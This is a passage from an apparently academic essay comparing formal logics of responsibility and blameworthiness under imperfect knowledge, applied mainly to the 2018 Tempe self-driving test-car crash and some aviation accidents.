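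| Finding | Actor | Contributed to the crash? | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Operator | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Limited monitoring of operators | ATG | Yes | Not tested |
| Poor risk analysis | ATG | Yes | Not tested |
| Volvo's braking switched off | ATG | Yes | Not tested |
| Weak safety culture | ATG | Yes | Not tested |
| Crossing outside a crosswalk | Pedestrian | Yes | None |
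| Lack of government oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Yes | None |
| Emergency response | Emergency services | No | None |

Four of the seven contributing failures are ATG's. Ryan and colleagues could not identify a specific legal duty behind any of these four, only established good practice for three of them, though a general duty of care toward other road users presumably still applied. They call the civil settlement a missed opportunity to test questions of liability.

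The moral labels are less convincing. Ryan and colleagues treat the weak safety culture as morally attributable to ATG, but they give ATG only causal responsibility for the poor risk analysis. They reason that the poor analysis may not have been voluntary, because staff were under pressure to deliver and felt unable to raise safety concerns. That might excuse an individual engineer, but it is a weak excuse for the company, which was at least partly the source of the pressure.

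The model makes no similar allowance for the operator. It assigns her moral accountability for poor monitoring and late intervention, based on the NTSB report and the outcome of the criminal case. It therefore cannot be an independent check on whether she deserved her conviction. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that judgments of accountability may be highly subjective and leave better criteria to future work.

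The diagram clearly shows how one failure made another worse. Poor risk analysis affected the ADS, which warned the operator late and left her with less help just when she needed it.

### "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O"

The arrows in that diagram follow a scheme by Porter and colleagues, who analyze every claim of responsibility as "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O." An occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. An asterisk marks an AI system's decisions, actions and omissions. These can be causes, but the system cannot be morally or legally responsible for anything. An investigator who traces a death to a machine's omission therefore still has to look for the people and institutions responsible for it.

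The procedure is to choose the occurrence of interest, map its causes, and then add roles, liability and moral responsibility in turn. The August 2025 revision, apparently the latest work in this line, uses Tempe only for brief examples. It presents the operator as an example of a liability sink, and Uber as an example of a company that may also be at fault because of weak safeguards and a poor safety culture. Its full worked example is an invented collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one, in which the crewless ship's remote operator sees the danger but loses the connection before he can steer away.

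Porter and colleagues conclude that his failure to send the command is not morally attributable to him, because he had no control over it. They then ask whether he could have raised the alarm with the other crew. If he could have, and had a duty to, he might be responsible for not doing so.

The Tempe crash also has to be divided into separate occurrences, including the operator's failure to brake in time, her earlier decision to look down, and ATG's decisions to remove the second crew member and to disable Volvo's brake. The question "Who was responsible for the crash?" combines all of these, which may be why people can argue about it for so long while agreeing on most of the facts.

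### What the models leave out

The causal models omit what a person knows, as the example of the guard with one button and one screen shows. The equations for what happens if he presses the button are the same whether or not the screen works, so if a worker dies because he did not press it, his degree of responsibility is 1 in both cases. But he knew how to save her only if the screen was working.

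The degree of blame takes account of the guard's uncertainty, but it does not show whether he had a plan that was sure to work. Suppose the screen is blank, and he thinks it equally likely that there is a worker under the door or a fire behind it. His degree of blame for a death is 1/2 whether or not he presses the button, which correctly reflects that the risk is the same either way. Now suppose a second button would have stopped the door and sealed off the smoke. Pressing it would have saved everyone in either case, but his degree of blame for doing nothing would still be 1/2.

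The role models have a similar gap. They can represent the late warning and the operator's task of watching the road, but they do not list the situations she could not tell apart at each moment. They therefore cannot be used to test whether any single action open to her would have worked in all of those situations. Porter and colleagues' knowledge condition comes closest, but it covers only what she could reasonably have foreseen.

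## Defining responsibility by ability and knowledge

Baier and colleagues point out that knowledge, agency and the order of events are hard to represent in causal models. A game can represent all three because it specifies who moves when, what each player can do, and which situations she cannot tell apart. Most definitions of responsibility in this tradition start from the principle of alternative possibilities, under which a person is responsible for something only if she could have done otherwise. They differ on what "could have" means when she did not know which action would work.

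### A game with two buttons

A simple game shows how the definitions differ. A player must press either a red button or a blue one. In state 1, red is safe and blue kills someone. In state 2, the reverse is true. The player cannot tell which state she is in. She is in state 1 and presses blue, so someone dies.

This is the same situation as the guard with the blank screen, except that both of his options are now buttons. The definitions also need an exact statement of the harm, called the outcome formula, which logicians usually write as φ. In this example, φ is "someone dies."

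### Ability alone

The simplest definition ignores knowledge. It comes from the logicians Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*. They call any set of agents a coalition, even a set of one. A coalition C is blamable for φ if:

- φ is true, and
- there is an action profile s for C (one action for each member) such that φ is false in every play in which C acts according to s.

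A play is one complete run of the game, including everyone's actions and the outcome. Since the second condition covers every play, C's actions must work whatever anyone else does and however chance turns out.

In one example, a four-year-old boy in California accidentally shot and killed his two-year-old cousin, and the police arrested her grandfather over the gun. He is blamable because locking the gun away would have prevented the death, even though leaving it out did not guarantee that anyone would die. Under a rival family of definitions, known as "seeing to it," an agent is responsible if her action guaranteed the outcome. These definitions fit supervisory control poorly, because the operator's typical failing is an omission that leaves the outcome open.

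This first definition doesn't account for different starting states, so we have to apply it to state 1 by itself. In state 1, pressing red always avoids a death, so the player is blamable for pressing blue. She would likewise be blamable for pressing red in state 2, so under this definition she is to blame whenever she is unlucky.

When agents act in turn, ability also depends on who goes first. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) illustrates this with Montana's clemency procedure, in which a board could either deny a prisoner's petition or recommend it to the governor, who then decided. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible for the prisoner staying in jail because he could have freed the prisoner, while the board is not responsible because it could not have guaranteed the release. If the governor had to act first, their positions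 would be reversed.

Shi works backward from the end of the game to find who could have prevented the harm. Shi first marks every ending without the harm, then each of the agent's own decision points where at least one choice leads to a marked point, and each of the other agents' decision points where every choice does. The agent is responsible if the harm happened and the game passed through a marked point on the way.

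### Knowing which action would work

To represent knowledge, a model must specify which states each agent cannot tell apart. Logicians write s ∼_a s′ when agent a cannot distinguish state s from state s′. The agent must have the same actions available in both states, because otherwise she could tell them apart by her options.

A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in all the states an agent cannot tell apart. "Press red in state 1 and blue in state 2" would always work, but it is not uniform, so the player cannot carry it out. Her only uniform strategies are to press red in both states or blue in both, and each fails in one state.

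The gap between having a safe action and knowing which one it is comes down to the order of two phrases:

- In every state she considers possible, some button is safe. (∀s′ ∼ s, ∃b: b is safe in s′)
- Some button is safe in every state she considers possible. (∃b, ∀s′ ∼ s: b is safe in s′)

The first is true in the two-button game and the second is false. Because the player knows how the buttons work, she knows that she has a way to prevent the death, but she does not know what it is.

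Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, build the second statement into their definition. A play is now a triple (α, δ, ω), where α is the initial state, δ is everyone's actions and ω is the outcome. They write B_C φ for "C is blamable for φ." It holds in the play (α, δ, ω) if:

- φ is true in (α, δ, ω), and
- there is an action profile s for C such that for every play (α′, δ′, ω′), if α ∼_C α′ and C acts in δ′ according to s, then φ is false in (α′, δ′, ω′).

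C is blamable for a harm when the harm happened and C had one course of action that would have prevented it in every state that C could not distinguish from the real one. Having such a course of action means that C knew how to prevent the harm. The player with two buttons did not know how to prevent the harm, so she is not blamable.

Their own example has the same structure. A truck with failed brakes is heading for an intersection, and the driver of a car can avoid it either by slowing down or by speeding up, depending on how fast the truck is going. She cannot tell the truck's speed, picks the wrong option and crashes. She is not blamable, but a self-driving car that received the truck's exact speed by radio and still slowed down would be. (The definition applies to any agent that has actions and information. Porter and colleagues, who hold that an AI system cannot be morally responsible,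 would reject the second verdict as a moral one.)

The relevant knowledge is what C had before acting. C does not need to know that the harm happened, so a murderer who never learns that his victim died is still blamable. The logic also has an attractive property that Naumov and Tao call knowledge of fairness, which means that if C is blamable for φ, then C knew beforehand that it would be blamable if φ came about. As a result, nobody can discover afterward that she was to blame because of a fact she had no way to know.

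### Strategic responsibility

Most accidents unfold over several steps. In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (2019), Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues model a system that moves from state to state as the agents act, and define a group Γ's responsibility for a set S of harmful states. The set out(q, Z) contains every course of events that could follow from state q if the group carries out strategy Z.

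Γ is forward responsible for S in state q if:

- Γ has a uniform strategy Z such that every state on every course of events in out(q, Z) is outside S, and
- no smaller group within Γ has such a strategy.

Γ is backward responsible if the system has ended up in S and Γ met these conditions at some state on the way there. Forward responsibility is useful for assigning tasks and backward responsibility for explaining failures.

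The two-button game exposes a problem with this definition. "Press red in both states" is a uniform strategy, and it is safe from state 1, the real state. The definition therefore makes the player backward responsible, even though she had no reason to prefer red. It requires that she could carry out the plan, but not that she knew it would succeed. Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe a responsible group as one that could have prevented the harm "given their knowledge," so they probably did not want this result. The obvious repair is to require the strategy to work from every state that the group cannot distinguish from q.

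Their main example does not reveal the flaw. Four leaders visit a king. N and E carry pills with 1 gram and 3 grams of poison, while W and S carry pills with 3 grams and 5 grams of another substance. Each substance neutralizes the other gram for gram, but 4 leftover grams of either are fatal. N and E have access to the king's wine first, then W and S, and nobody sees what the others do. All four drop their pills into the wine, which leaves 4 grams of the second substance, and the king dies.

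None of the four could have saved the king alone. Yazdanpanah and colleagues find four responsible groups: N and S, E and S, W and S, and the trio of N, E and W. W and S had two ways to save the king. If W had dropped his pill and S had kept his, the king would have lived whatever N and E had done. If W had kept his pill and S had dropped his, the king would also have lived, but only because N and E had already poisoned the wine; otherwise, S's 5 grams would have killed him. W and S could have known that the first plan would work, but not that the second would. The first plan alone makes them responsible even under the stricter test.

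### Forward, strategic backward and causal backward responsibility

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, by Baier, Funke and Majumdar, makes this criticism and offers three definitions in place of two. The game is a tree in which players take turns and a player called Nature makes the random choices. An information set contains the states that a player cannot tell apart. E is the harm, and ρ is the play that actually ended in E.

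| Type of responsibility | Condition for coalition C | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | C has a strategy σ such that every play that follows σ avoids E | C had a plan at the start that was sure to prevent the harm |
| Strategic backward | There is a state s on ρ, and a strategy σ for C that agrees with ρ until s, such that every play that passes through the information set of s and then follows σ avoids E | At some moment on the way to the harm, C knew how to prevent it |
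| Causal backward | C has a strategy σ′ such that every play avoids E if C follows σ′, the others keep to their actual strategies, and Nature chooses as it did on ρ | C could have prevented the harm if everything else had stayed the same |

In each case, C must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller group within it satisfies the condition.

If Nature chooses the state in the two-button game, the player is neither forward nor strategically backward responsible, because neither button is safe in every state she cannot rule out. She is causally backward responsible, because pressing red would have prevented the death once Nature had picked state 1. Baier, Funke and Majumdar prove that causal backward responsibility, applied to a causal model, picks out exactly the but-for causes. It therefore adds nothing to a causal analysis of the player's action, while strategic backward responsibility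 also depends on whether she knew what to do.

The first two types differ if a screen sometimes shows the player which state she is in. She is still not forward responsible, because on some runs she has to guess. But if the screen is working and she presses the wrong button anyway, she is strategically backward responsible for that death. If no player forgets what she has seen or done, a coalition can prevent the harm from the outset if and only if it contains a strategically responsible group on every play that ends in harm.

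Strategic backward responsibility also covers every moment leading up to the harm. The guard who turned his chair around to watch a film is responsible because, before he turned, he had a plan that was sure to prevent the harm.

In another of their examples, four bystanders arrive one after another at an accident with three victims, and each can help one victim. Only the first and third help, and one victim dies. Only the fourth bystander is strategically responsible, because he knew that his help would save the last victim. The second could not be sure that enough people would help after him. Excusing him for that reason seems a little generous, since he did nothing while two people were in need.

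### Groups that know more than their members

Suppose an observer now joins the player. The observer can see which state the game is in but has no buttons. Neither of them knows how to prevent a death by their own actions, but together they have the information and the buttons.

Logicians capture this with distributed knowledge, which is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. Two states are indistinguishable to a group only if they are indistinguishable to every member:

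α ∼_C α′ if and only if α ∼_a α′ for every agent a in C.

The observer can tell state 1 from state 2, so the pair can too. The pair therefore knows that pressing red is safe, and under Naumov and Tao's definition it is blamable for the death, although neither member is. Baier, Funke and Majumdar get the same result because they treat a coalition as one player with all its members' information.

This claim covers what the pair could have done if they had shared their information, but not whether they could have shared it. Their distributed knowledge is the same whether they sit side by side or have a soundproof wall between them. An investigator therefore also has to check whether the members had a working communication channel and enough time to use it.

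The definitions also differ on whether a blamable group can include unnecessary members. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, any larger group that includes the pair is also blamable, even if it contains people who could not have contributed anything. They defend this as normal English, since people blame millennials for the decline of American cheese without meaning that every millennial dislikes it. The minimality condition in the other two accounts excludes such people, which seems better for an accident investigation because being included in a blamable group can damage someone's reputation.

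### Duty to warn

The observer may still seem to be at fault individually if she watched the player hesitate and did not speak up. Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, define a form of responsibility for this situation. They write B_C^D φ when one coalition, C, knew how another coalition, D, could have prevented φ. It holds in a play (α, δ, ω) if:

- φ is true in (α, δ, ω), and
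- there is an action profile s for D such that for every play (α′, δ′, ω′), if α ∼_C α′ and D acts in δ′ according to s, then φ is false in (α′, δ′, ω′).

The only change from their earlier definition is that the actions belong to D and the knowledge belongs to C. If C and D are the same, the two definitions coincide. In the two-button game, the observer knew that the player could prevent the death by pressing red, so the formula is true with the observer as C and the player as D.

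The name comes from a legal duty that the California Supreme Court recognized in 1976. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, killed an undergraduate, Tatiana Tarasoff. Less than two months earlier, he had told a university psychiatrist that he intended to buy a gun and murder her, and the psychiatrist told the campus police. Naumov and Tao model the case with two states, one in which Poddar's depression peaks in October and one in which it peaks in November. Tarasoff's parents could take her away for one of those months but did not know which would be dangerous. The university knew which month it was, and therefore knew how the parents could have saved her.

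The formula falls short of a duty to warn in two ways. It does not require C to have had any means of warning D, so the observer behind a soundproof wall also meets the definition. It also covers only what C actually knew, whereas the court's rule extends to a therapist who, by the standards of the profession, "should determine" that a patient is dangerous. A therapist who carelessly failed to notice the danger might breach the legal duty without satisfying the formula.

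### Probability and the cost of the alternative

Knowing how to prevent a harm is all or nothing. If the player thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she is in state 1, neither button is certain to be safe, so under a know-how test she is no more to blame for pressing blue than if the odds were even, although most people would think she was more to blame.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use probabilities instead. They start from what the agent believed before acting, assuming that her beliefs were reasonable. They compare the action she took, a, with an alternative, a′, and measure how much more likely a made the harm:

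δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if she does a) − Pr(φ if she does a′)).

At even odds, red and blue are equally dangerous, so δ is 0 and the player is not blameworthy. If she is 90 percent sure of state 1, blue has a 90 percent chance of killing someone and red 10 percent, so δ is 0.8. Chockler and Halpern's older degree of blame would still be 1/2 at even odds, as it was for the guard.

The comparison is always about a particular outcome. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if the agent does nothing, and pulling a lever gives only the sixth a chance of survival. An agent who does nothing has some blame for the sixth death, but none for the other five. An investigator who treats all six deaths as one outcome formula, "people die," would find that the agent could have made no difference.

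The second ingredient is cost. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. His inaction made Tom's death certain when it was avoidable, but few people would blame him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore reduce the blame when the alternative would have cost the agent more:

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

Here c is the expected cost of an action to the agent, which may include effort, time, distress or danger. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

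Suppose the game has a third, white button that is safe in both states but injures the player, at a cost of 10 units. Red and blue have no cost. At even odds, pressing blue raises the probability of a death by 1/2 compared with pressing white. With N set to 20, her degree of blameworthiness is 1/2 × 10/20, or 1/4. With N set to 100, it is 0.45. Nothing in the definition determines N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that how much to reduce the blame is somewhat subjective. The formula is useful because it makes that judgment explicit, but it would be a mistake to treat the result as a measurement.

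In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) recognize excuses without using probabilities. They hold the other agents' strategies fixed, much as in causal backward responsibility, and look for a different strategy that would have prevented the harm. They treat this alternative as an accusation that the agent could have acted differently. She is liable only if the alternative would also have been at least as good as her actual strategy whatever the others did. If it could have turned out worse than what she did, she has an excuse.

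In their model, everyone knows the starting state, so to apply it to the two-button game we have to imagine another agent secretly choosing which button is safe. The accusation is that the player should have pressed red. Her excuse is that red would have been worse if the other agent had chosen differently, so she is not liable.

Two changes to the game show how the definitions differ. The first adds the white button, this time at no cost. The second also adds a third state, with a probability of 1 percent, in which someone dies whatever she presses. The other two states remain equally likely. In every version, the real state is 1 and she presses blue.

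| Definition | Red and blue only | White button added | White button and hopeless state added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability alone (Naumov and Tao) | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Knowing how to prevent (Naumov and Tao) | Not responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Backward responsibility (Yazdanpanah and colleagues) | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Forward and strategic backward (Baier, Funke and Majumdar) | Not responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
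| Causal backward (Baier, Funke and Majumdar) | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Liability (Parker and colleagues) | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Degree of blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

The last column shows a problem with the know-how definitions. Pressing white was clearly the right move and would have worked, but a 1 percent chance that nothing would help is enough to excuse the player completely. Almost every real accident involves a similar possibility, such as brake failure. Anyone who applies a know-how test to a real case therefore has to leave remote possibilities out of the model and be able to justify leaving them out.

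Only the last two definitions give what seems to be the right answer in all three versions, but both have practical drawbacks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's requires probabilities that nobody wrote down at the time. Parker and colleagues admit that theirs requires full knowledge of every agent's strategy, which is hard to get when some of the agents are people.

Most of the definitions so far also require the harm to have happened. The exceptions are forward responsibility, which concerns what a group could guarantee beforehand, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness, which compares the risks and costs of actions before anyone knows the outcome. Some offenses do not require harm either, including endangerment, to which the Tempe operator pleaded guilty. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) proposes a logic for such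 cases that combines probability, strategic power, time and knowledge.

### Responsibility gaps and lost information

If the player in the two-button game is not responsible and nobody else was involved, then nobody is responsible for the death. Naumov and Tao (2025) call this a responsibility gap in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. Gaps also occur when everyone is fully informed. To launch certain American nuclear missiles, the president must authorize the launch and two officers must turn their keys at the same time. Any of the three could stop a launch, so all of them are responsible if it happens. If it doesn't happen, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a launch alone.

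There is a proof that, with full information and a yes-or-no decision, a procedure avoids responsibility gaps only if every way it can unfold includes a moment when one person could have settled the matter either way. A dean who hands an unpopular decision to a committee remains responsible for the result, because she could have decided it herself. The committee members are not individually responsible, because none of them could settle a majority vote alone.

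When people lack information, the analysis needs a definition of knowing how to reach an outcome over several steps. The natural approach is to work backward, as Shi does, and apply the knowledge test at every step. An agent knows how to reach outcome o from a decision point v if a single action d, taken at every point she cannot distinguish from v, leads only to points from which she knows how to reach o. At an ending, she knows how to reach o if the outcome there is o.

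Naumov and Tao object that this misjudges an agent whose own actions can make her lose information. Their counterexample is a fairly intricate tree, but a variation on the button game makes the same point. A player can enter a safe room, where both buttons are harmless, or a deadly room, where either button kills someone. She knows which room is which, but forgets which one she chose as soon as she goes in. She enters the deadly room, presses a button, and someone dies.

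She is plainly responsible, because she knew that she could enter the safe room and that nothing she did there would hurt anyone. But the step-by-step definition excuses her. Once inside the safe room, she cannot tell it from the deadly one, and neither button is safe in both rooms. Under the definition, she therefore does not know how to avoid a death from inside the safe room, so entering it does not count as a way to avoid one.

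Naumov and Tao repair the definition by letting a decision point v also qualify if every action available there leads to a qualifying point, even if the agent does not know what to do at v. The safe room now qualifies because both buttons are harmless, so the choice between the rooms qualifies too, and the player is responsible. They call this epistemic responsibility. The added condition does not make anyone responsible for a bad guess, because when a point qualifies this way, the harm can happen only if the agent later passes through a point where she knew which action to take and did something else.

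The objection applies to definitions that repeat the knowledge test at each later step, but not to those that judge a whole plan from a single moment. "Enter the safe room, then press red" is a uniform strategy that is sure to work from the moment of choice, so the player is responsible under Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition. Baier, Funke and Majumdar rule out forgetting by assuming that players remember what they have seen and done.

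Naumov and Tao concede that the unrepaired definition seems to work for agents with perfect memory, and that most procedures do not make anyone forget. As exceptions, they give a hiring committee that must ignore anything outside the application and a jury that a judge tells to disregard some evidence. By contrast, an operator who looks away from a screen remembers everything she has seen but stops learning anything new. Even the unrepaired definition can hold her responsible if she knew beforehand that she would find out in time what to do if she kept watching.

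## Turning an accident timeline into a model of knowledge and time

An accident report gives a timeline, but the definitions of responsibility apply to games. Converting the timeline into a game involves many small decisions, some of which can change who counts as responsible. The investigator needs to write these decisions down so that readers can dispute them.

### The procedure

The result should be a finite game tree like those in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, with a label on each ending that shows whether the harm happened. An investigator can build such a tree and test it in nine steps:

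1. Choose the agents, meaning the people and organizations whose responsibility is in question. Machines usually become part of the rules, because their software fixes what they do.
2. Cut the period before the harm into time steps.
3. List the state variables, which are the facts that affect the harm and could have been different.
4. List each agent's possible actions at each step, and how long each action takes to have an effect.
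5. Define what each agent observes in each state.
6. Add the alternative histories that could have occurred, as far as anyone could tell at the time.
7. Work out which histories each agent cannot tell apart. Two histories look the same to her if she has made the same observations and taken the same actions in both.
8. Write the outcome formula.
9. At every step, test whether the agent had one plan that would have made the formula false in all the histories she could not rule out.

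### The Tempe model

The operator is the main agent in the Tempe model, and the ADS is part of the rules. ATG is also an agent, but it made its choices months earlier, so it gets a single decision point before the drive. ATG could not know then whether anyone would be in the road on a particular night or whether the operator would be watching, so it has four possible situations to consider. Herzberg's crossing is a given, so an investigator who wanted to assess her conduct would have to make her an agent too.

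For the operator, there are two worlds. In the crossing world, Herzberg is walking across the road, and in the empty-road world, nobody is there. The operator makes a decision once a second, from 6 seconds to 1 second before the impact. These times are counted back from the actual impact, so the labels stay the same even if the operator brakes and the car reaches Herzberg's path later or not at all.

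The state variables are whether someone is crossing, where the operator is looking, whether the brakes are on and whether the ADS has sounded an alert. At each point, the operator can look down, watch the road or brake. The model leaves out steering, although she did steer left at the last moment. Watching the road has no effect on the car, but it changes which worlds she can tell apart a second later. A plan can therefore include watching, as in "watch the road, and brake if someone is crossing." This plan is uniform because the decision to brake depends only on what she has seen by then.

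In the model, an operator understands what is on the road one second after she turns her eyes to it, and the brakes come on one second after she decides to use them. The total delay of 2 seconds matches the lower end of the NTSB's estimate of how long an attentive operator would have had to respond. It is also close to the roughly 1.7 seconds the operator took between looking up and braking on the night of the crash.

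To prevent the collision, the brakes must come on at least 2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's estimate implies about the same deadline, because if the operator could first have noticed Herzberg 3.9 seconds before the impact and then had about 2 seconds to respond, she had to be braking by about 1.9 seconds before it.

| Seconds before impact | Crossing world | Empty-road world | Could an operator who kept watching tell them apart? | Could one who kept looking down? | What the operator did |
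|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Herzberg is in the turn lanes, outside a driver's normal scan | Road clear | No | No | Looked down |
| 5 | Herzberg is still in the turn lanes; the ADS predicts that she will stay still | Road clear | No | No | Kept looking down |
| 4 | Herzberg enters the left through lane as the car leaves the curve | Road clear; the car leaves the curve | Not yet | No | Kept looking down |
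| 3 | Herzberg is in the left through lane; the ADS keeps changing her class | Road clear | Yes | No | Kept looking down |
| 2 | Herzberg is close to the car's lane | Road clear | Yes | No | Kept looking down |
| 1 | Herzberg is in front of the car, which is slowing for a turn; no alert | Road clear; the car is slowing for a turn | Yes | No | Looked up |

An operator looking down could not have told the two worlds apart by feel either, because the car would have slowed for its turn in both. The alert came after her last decision point.

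Suppose the operator looks down at 6, 5 and 4 seconds. At 3 seconds, her history in the crossing world is indistinguishable from her history in the empty-road world. If she watches the road at those three points instead, the histories differ at 3 seconds, because in the crossing world she has seen somebody.

The simplest outcome formula, φ, is "the car hits a person." But the operator can make φ false in both worlds without looking, either by refusing to drive or by braking hard early enough, since there is nobody to hit on an empty road. A second formula, ψ, is "the car hits a person, or it brakes hard on an empty road." A plan can make ψ false in both worlds only if the operator finds out which world she is in before deciding whether to brake.

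Using ψ expresses the ordinary requirement that a test car be able to travel down the road, without implying that a needless stop is as bad as a death. Running the test with both formulas is worthwhile because a reader may think that an operator who isn't watching ought to stop the car.

### Choices that can change the result

The length of the time steps matters most near the deadline for braking. With one-second steps, the brakes must come on at least 2 seconds before impact, because 1 second is too late. Half-second steps add a point at 1.5 seconds, and it isn't clear whether braking then would stop the car in time. The NTSB's estimate implies a deadline between about 1.9 and 1.6 seconds, so 1.5 would be slightly too late. But a car braking at 0.92 g from 45 mph stops in about 74 feet, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds. That calculation suggests 1.5 seconds is enough,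 but it ignores the time the brakes take to reach full force.

Shorter time steps are not always better. The NTSB gives the times of the operator's last glance only to about the nearest second, so a model with steps of a tenth of a second would be far more precise than the evidence.

The reaction delay can matter even more. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems (2013)*, which models what a pilot knows about an automated aircraft, assumes as an acknowledged simplification that the pilot draws every conclusion instantly. In the Tempe model, instant reactions would move the operator's deadline for looking up 2 seconds closer to the impact. A 3-second delay would move it earlier, and even an operator who never looked away would then brake too late unless she noticed Herzberg before the car left the curve. Three seconds is not an absurd figure, since the operator took that long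 to respond to the disengagement warning earlier in the trip.

Rungta, Brat and colleagues (2013), in *Aviation Safety*, found a similar sensitivity when they modeled the 2002 midair collision over Überlingen, Germany. An air traffic controller had told a passenger jet to descend while an onboard warning system was telling a cargo jet to do the same. In some simulations, the passenger jet began to descend at the moment the system issued its instructions, and the aircraft collided. In others, the passenger jet began to descend four or five seconds later, and the aircraft narrowly missed each other.

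Even the difference between those outcomes depends partly on how Rungta and colleagues defined a collision. They counted a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as a collision, and the narrow misses were by just over 100 feet.

Memory is usually easier to settle, because we can reasonably assume that nobody forgets anything in so short a time. Suppose the operator sees Herzberg and then looks down again. She still knows that someone is crossing, but in a model without memory, the two worlds become indistinguishable to her again as soon as she looks away, and we would excuse her for ignoring something she had just seen.

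Memory does not help if the earlier observation was the same in both worlds. Before her final glance down, the operator may have seen a road that looked clear, but it would have looked clear whether or not Herzberg was about to come into view. Seeing it might have made the empty-road world seem more likely, but it did not rule out the world in which Herzberg was about to appear.

The choice of which alternative worlds to include is the hardest to defend, because adding one world can reverse a verdict. Adding a world in which the brakes fail would excuse everyone under a know-how test, as the hopeless state did in the button game. In a world where another car is following closely, hard braking may cause a different collision, though this matters only if the outcome formula counts that collision.

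A reasonable rule is to admit a world if it fits what the agent had observed and people in her position were expected to plan for it. A world in which someone is crossing the road clearly meets this rule, because ATG trained its operators to watch for people crossing mid-block. A world in which a car is following probably does too, because other drivers had often hit ATG's cars from behind. A world in which the brakes suddenly fail probably does not, because brakes rarely fail and operators could do little to plan for it.

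The same list can introduce hindsight. An investigator who includes only what actually happened has, in effect, assumed that the operator knew someone was crossing and knew which actions would save Herzberg. This mistake is easy to make because the official timeline describes only one world.

One way to check for hindsight is to apply the list to a moment when nothing went wrong. On the first lap, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same section of Mill Avenue. Someone could have been crossing then too. An investigator who would include the possible world in which someone is crossing for the fatal glance, but not for the earlier one, is probably reasoning from the outcome.

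The assumptions about what an attentive operator would have seen need the same care. The sighting distance from the police test would be a poor basis for the table's fourth column, because the test driver knew to look for someone.

### Testing the model by computer

A model checker is a program that tests whether a formula holds in every situation a model allows. For questions about ability, researchers often use alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). In ATL, the claim that the operator can prevent the harm looks like this:

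⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ □ ¬φ

It means the operator has a strategy that keeps φ false from now on, whatever anyone else does. To test whether she knows how to do this, the checker must also require that the strategy be uniform and work from every history she cannot tell from the real one.

For a single agent who forgets nothing, the checker can work backward from the endings without the harm, as in Shi's method, but it marks groups of histories that look the same to the agent. It marks a group only if the same action works for every history in it. If it marks the group containing the real history at 4 seconds, the agent knew how to prevent the harm at that moment.

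The Tempe model is small enough for this to be easy. With two worlds and three actions at each of six points, it has at most 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 complete histories. Half-second steps would raise the maximum to just over a million.

Larger models quickly become impractical. Rungta and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to generate one history of the Überlingen collision. They estimated that generating all of them would take weeks, so they tried only the shortest, median and longest duration for each activity. About a third of these histories ended in a collision. That fraction depends on which durations they included, so it is not the probability of a collision.

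Their more systematic search still found the real order of events, which simulation had missed. On the night of the collision, the controller was also dealing with a third aircraft, which was arriving late. He finished handing it over to another control tower before the first onboard warning. In the ten simulations that Rungta and colleagues summarize, the handover always came after that warning. The search found histories in which it came before, some of which ended in a collision and some of which did not.

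*Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable (2011)* establishes that no program can answer every question of this kind. The difficulty comes from combining agents who see only part of the situation but remember everything they observe with games that can go on forever. Under these conditions, there is no general limit on how much of the past a successful plan might have to depend on.

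Strategy logic has the same problem, because it can express everything ATL can, as well as statements about particular strategies and who follows them. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information (2021)* partially solves this by looking for smaller parts of a model where the question can be answered. Any answer this method finds is correct, but it does not always find one.

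The limit does not apply if agents have no memory or bounded memory, as *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018) explains. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) notes that the problem is also decidable when strategies cover only sequences of states up to a fixed length. This second case is more useful for accidents because a reconstruction of the last six seconds has a fixed length. The model can therefore assume that the operator remembers everything, and a program can still check every plan.

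*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* shows that, for finite game trees, a program can check in polynomial time whether a given group is responsible. This means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. The tree can still grow exponentially with the number of steps, so an investigator has a practical reason to keep the model short.

### Earlier encodings of accidents

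Much of the earlier formal work on accidents comes from aviation. In the 1990s, Peter Ladkin and his colleagues developed Why-Because Analysis. The investigator lists the events and conditions behind an accident and connects two of them if the later one would not have happened without the earlier one. The resulting graph can include a pilot's mistaken belief as a cause, but it does not show whether the pilot knew how to prevent the accident.

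*Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2018) represents knowledge directly, building on a simpler logic that Ahrenbach developed with Alwyn Goodloe. Its main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009. Ice had probably blocked a speed sensor, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilot responded by pulling the nose up sharply.

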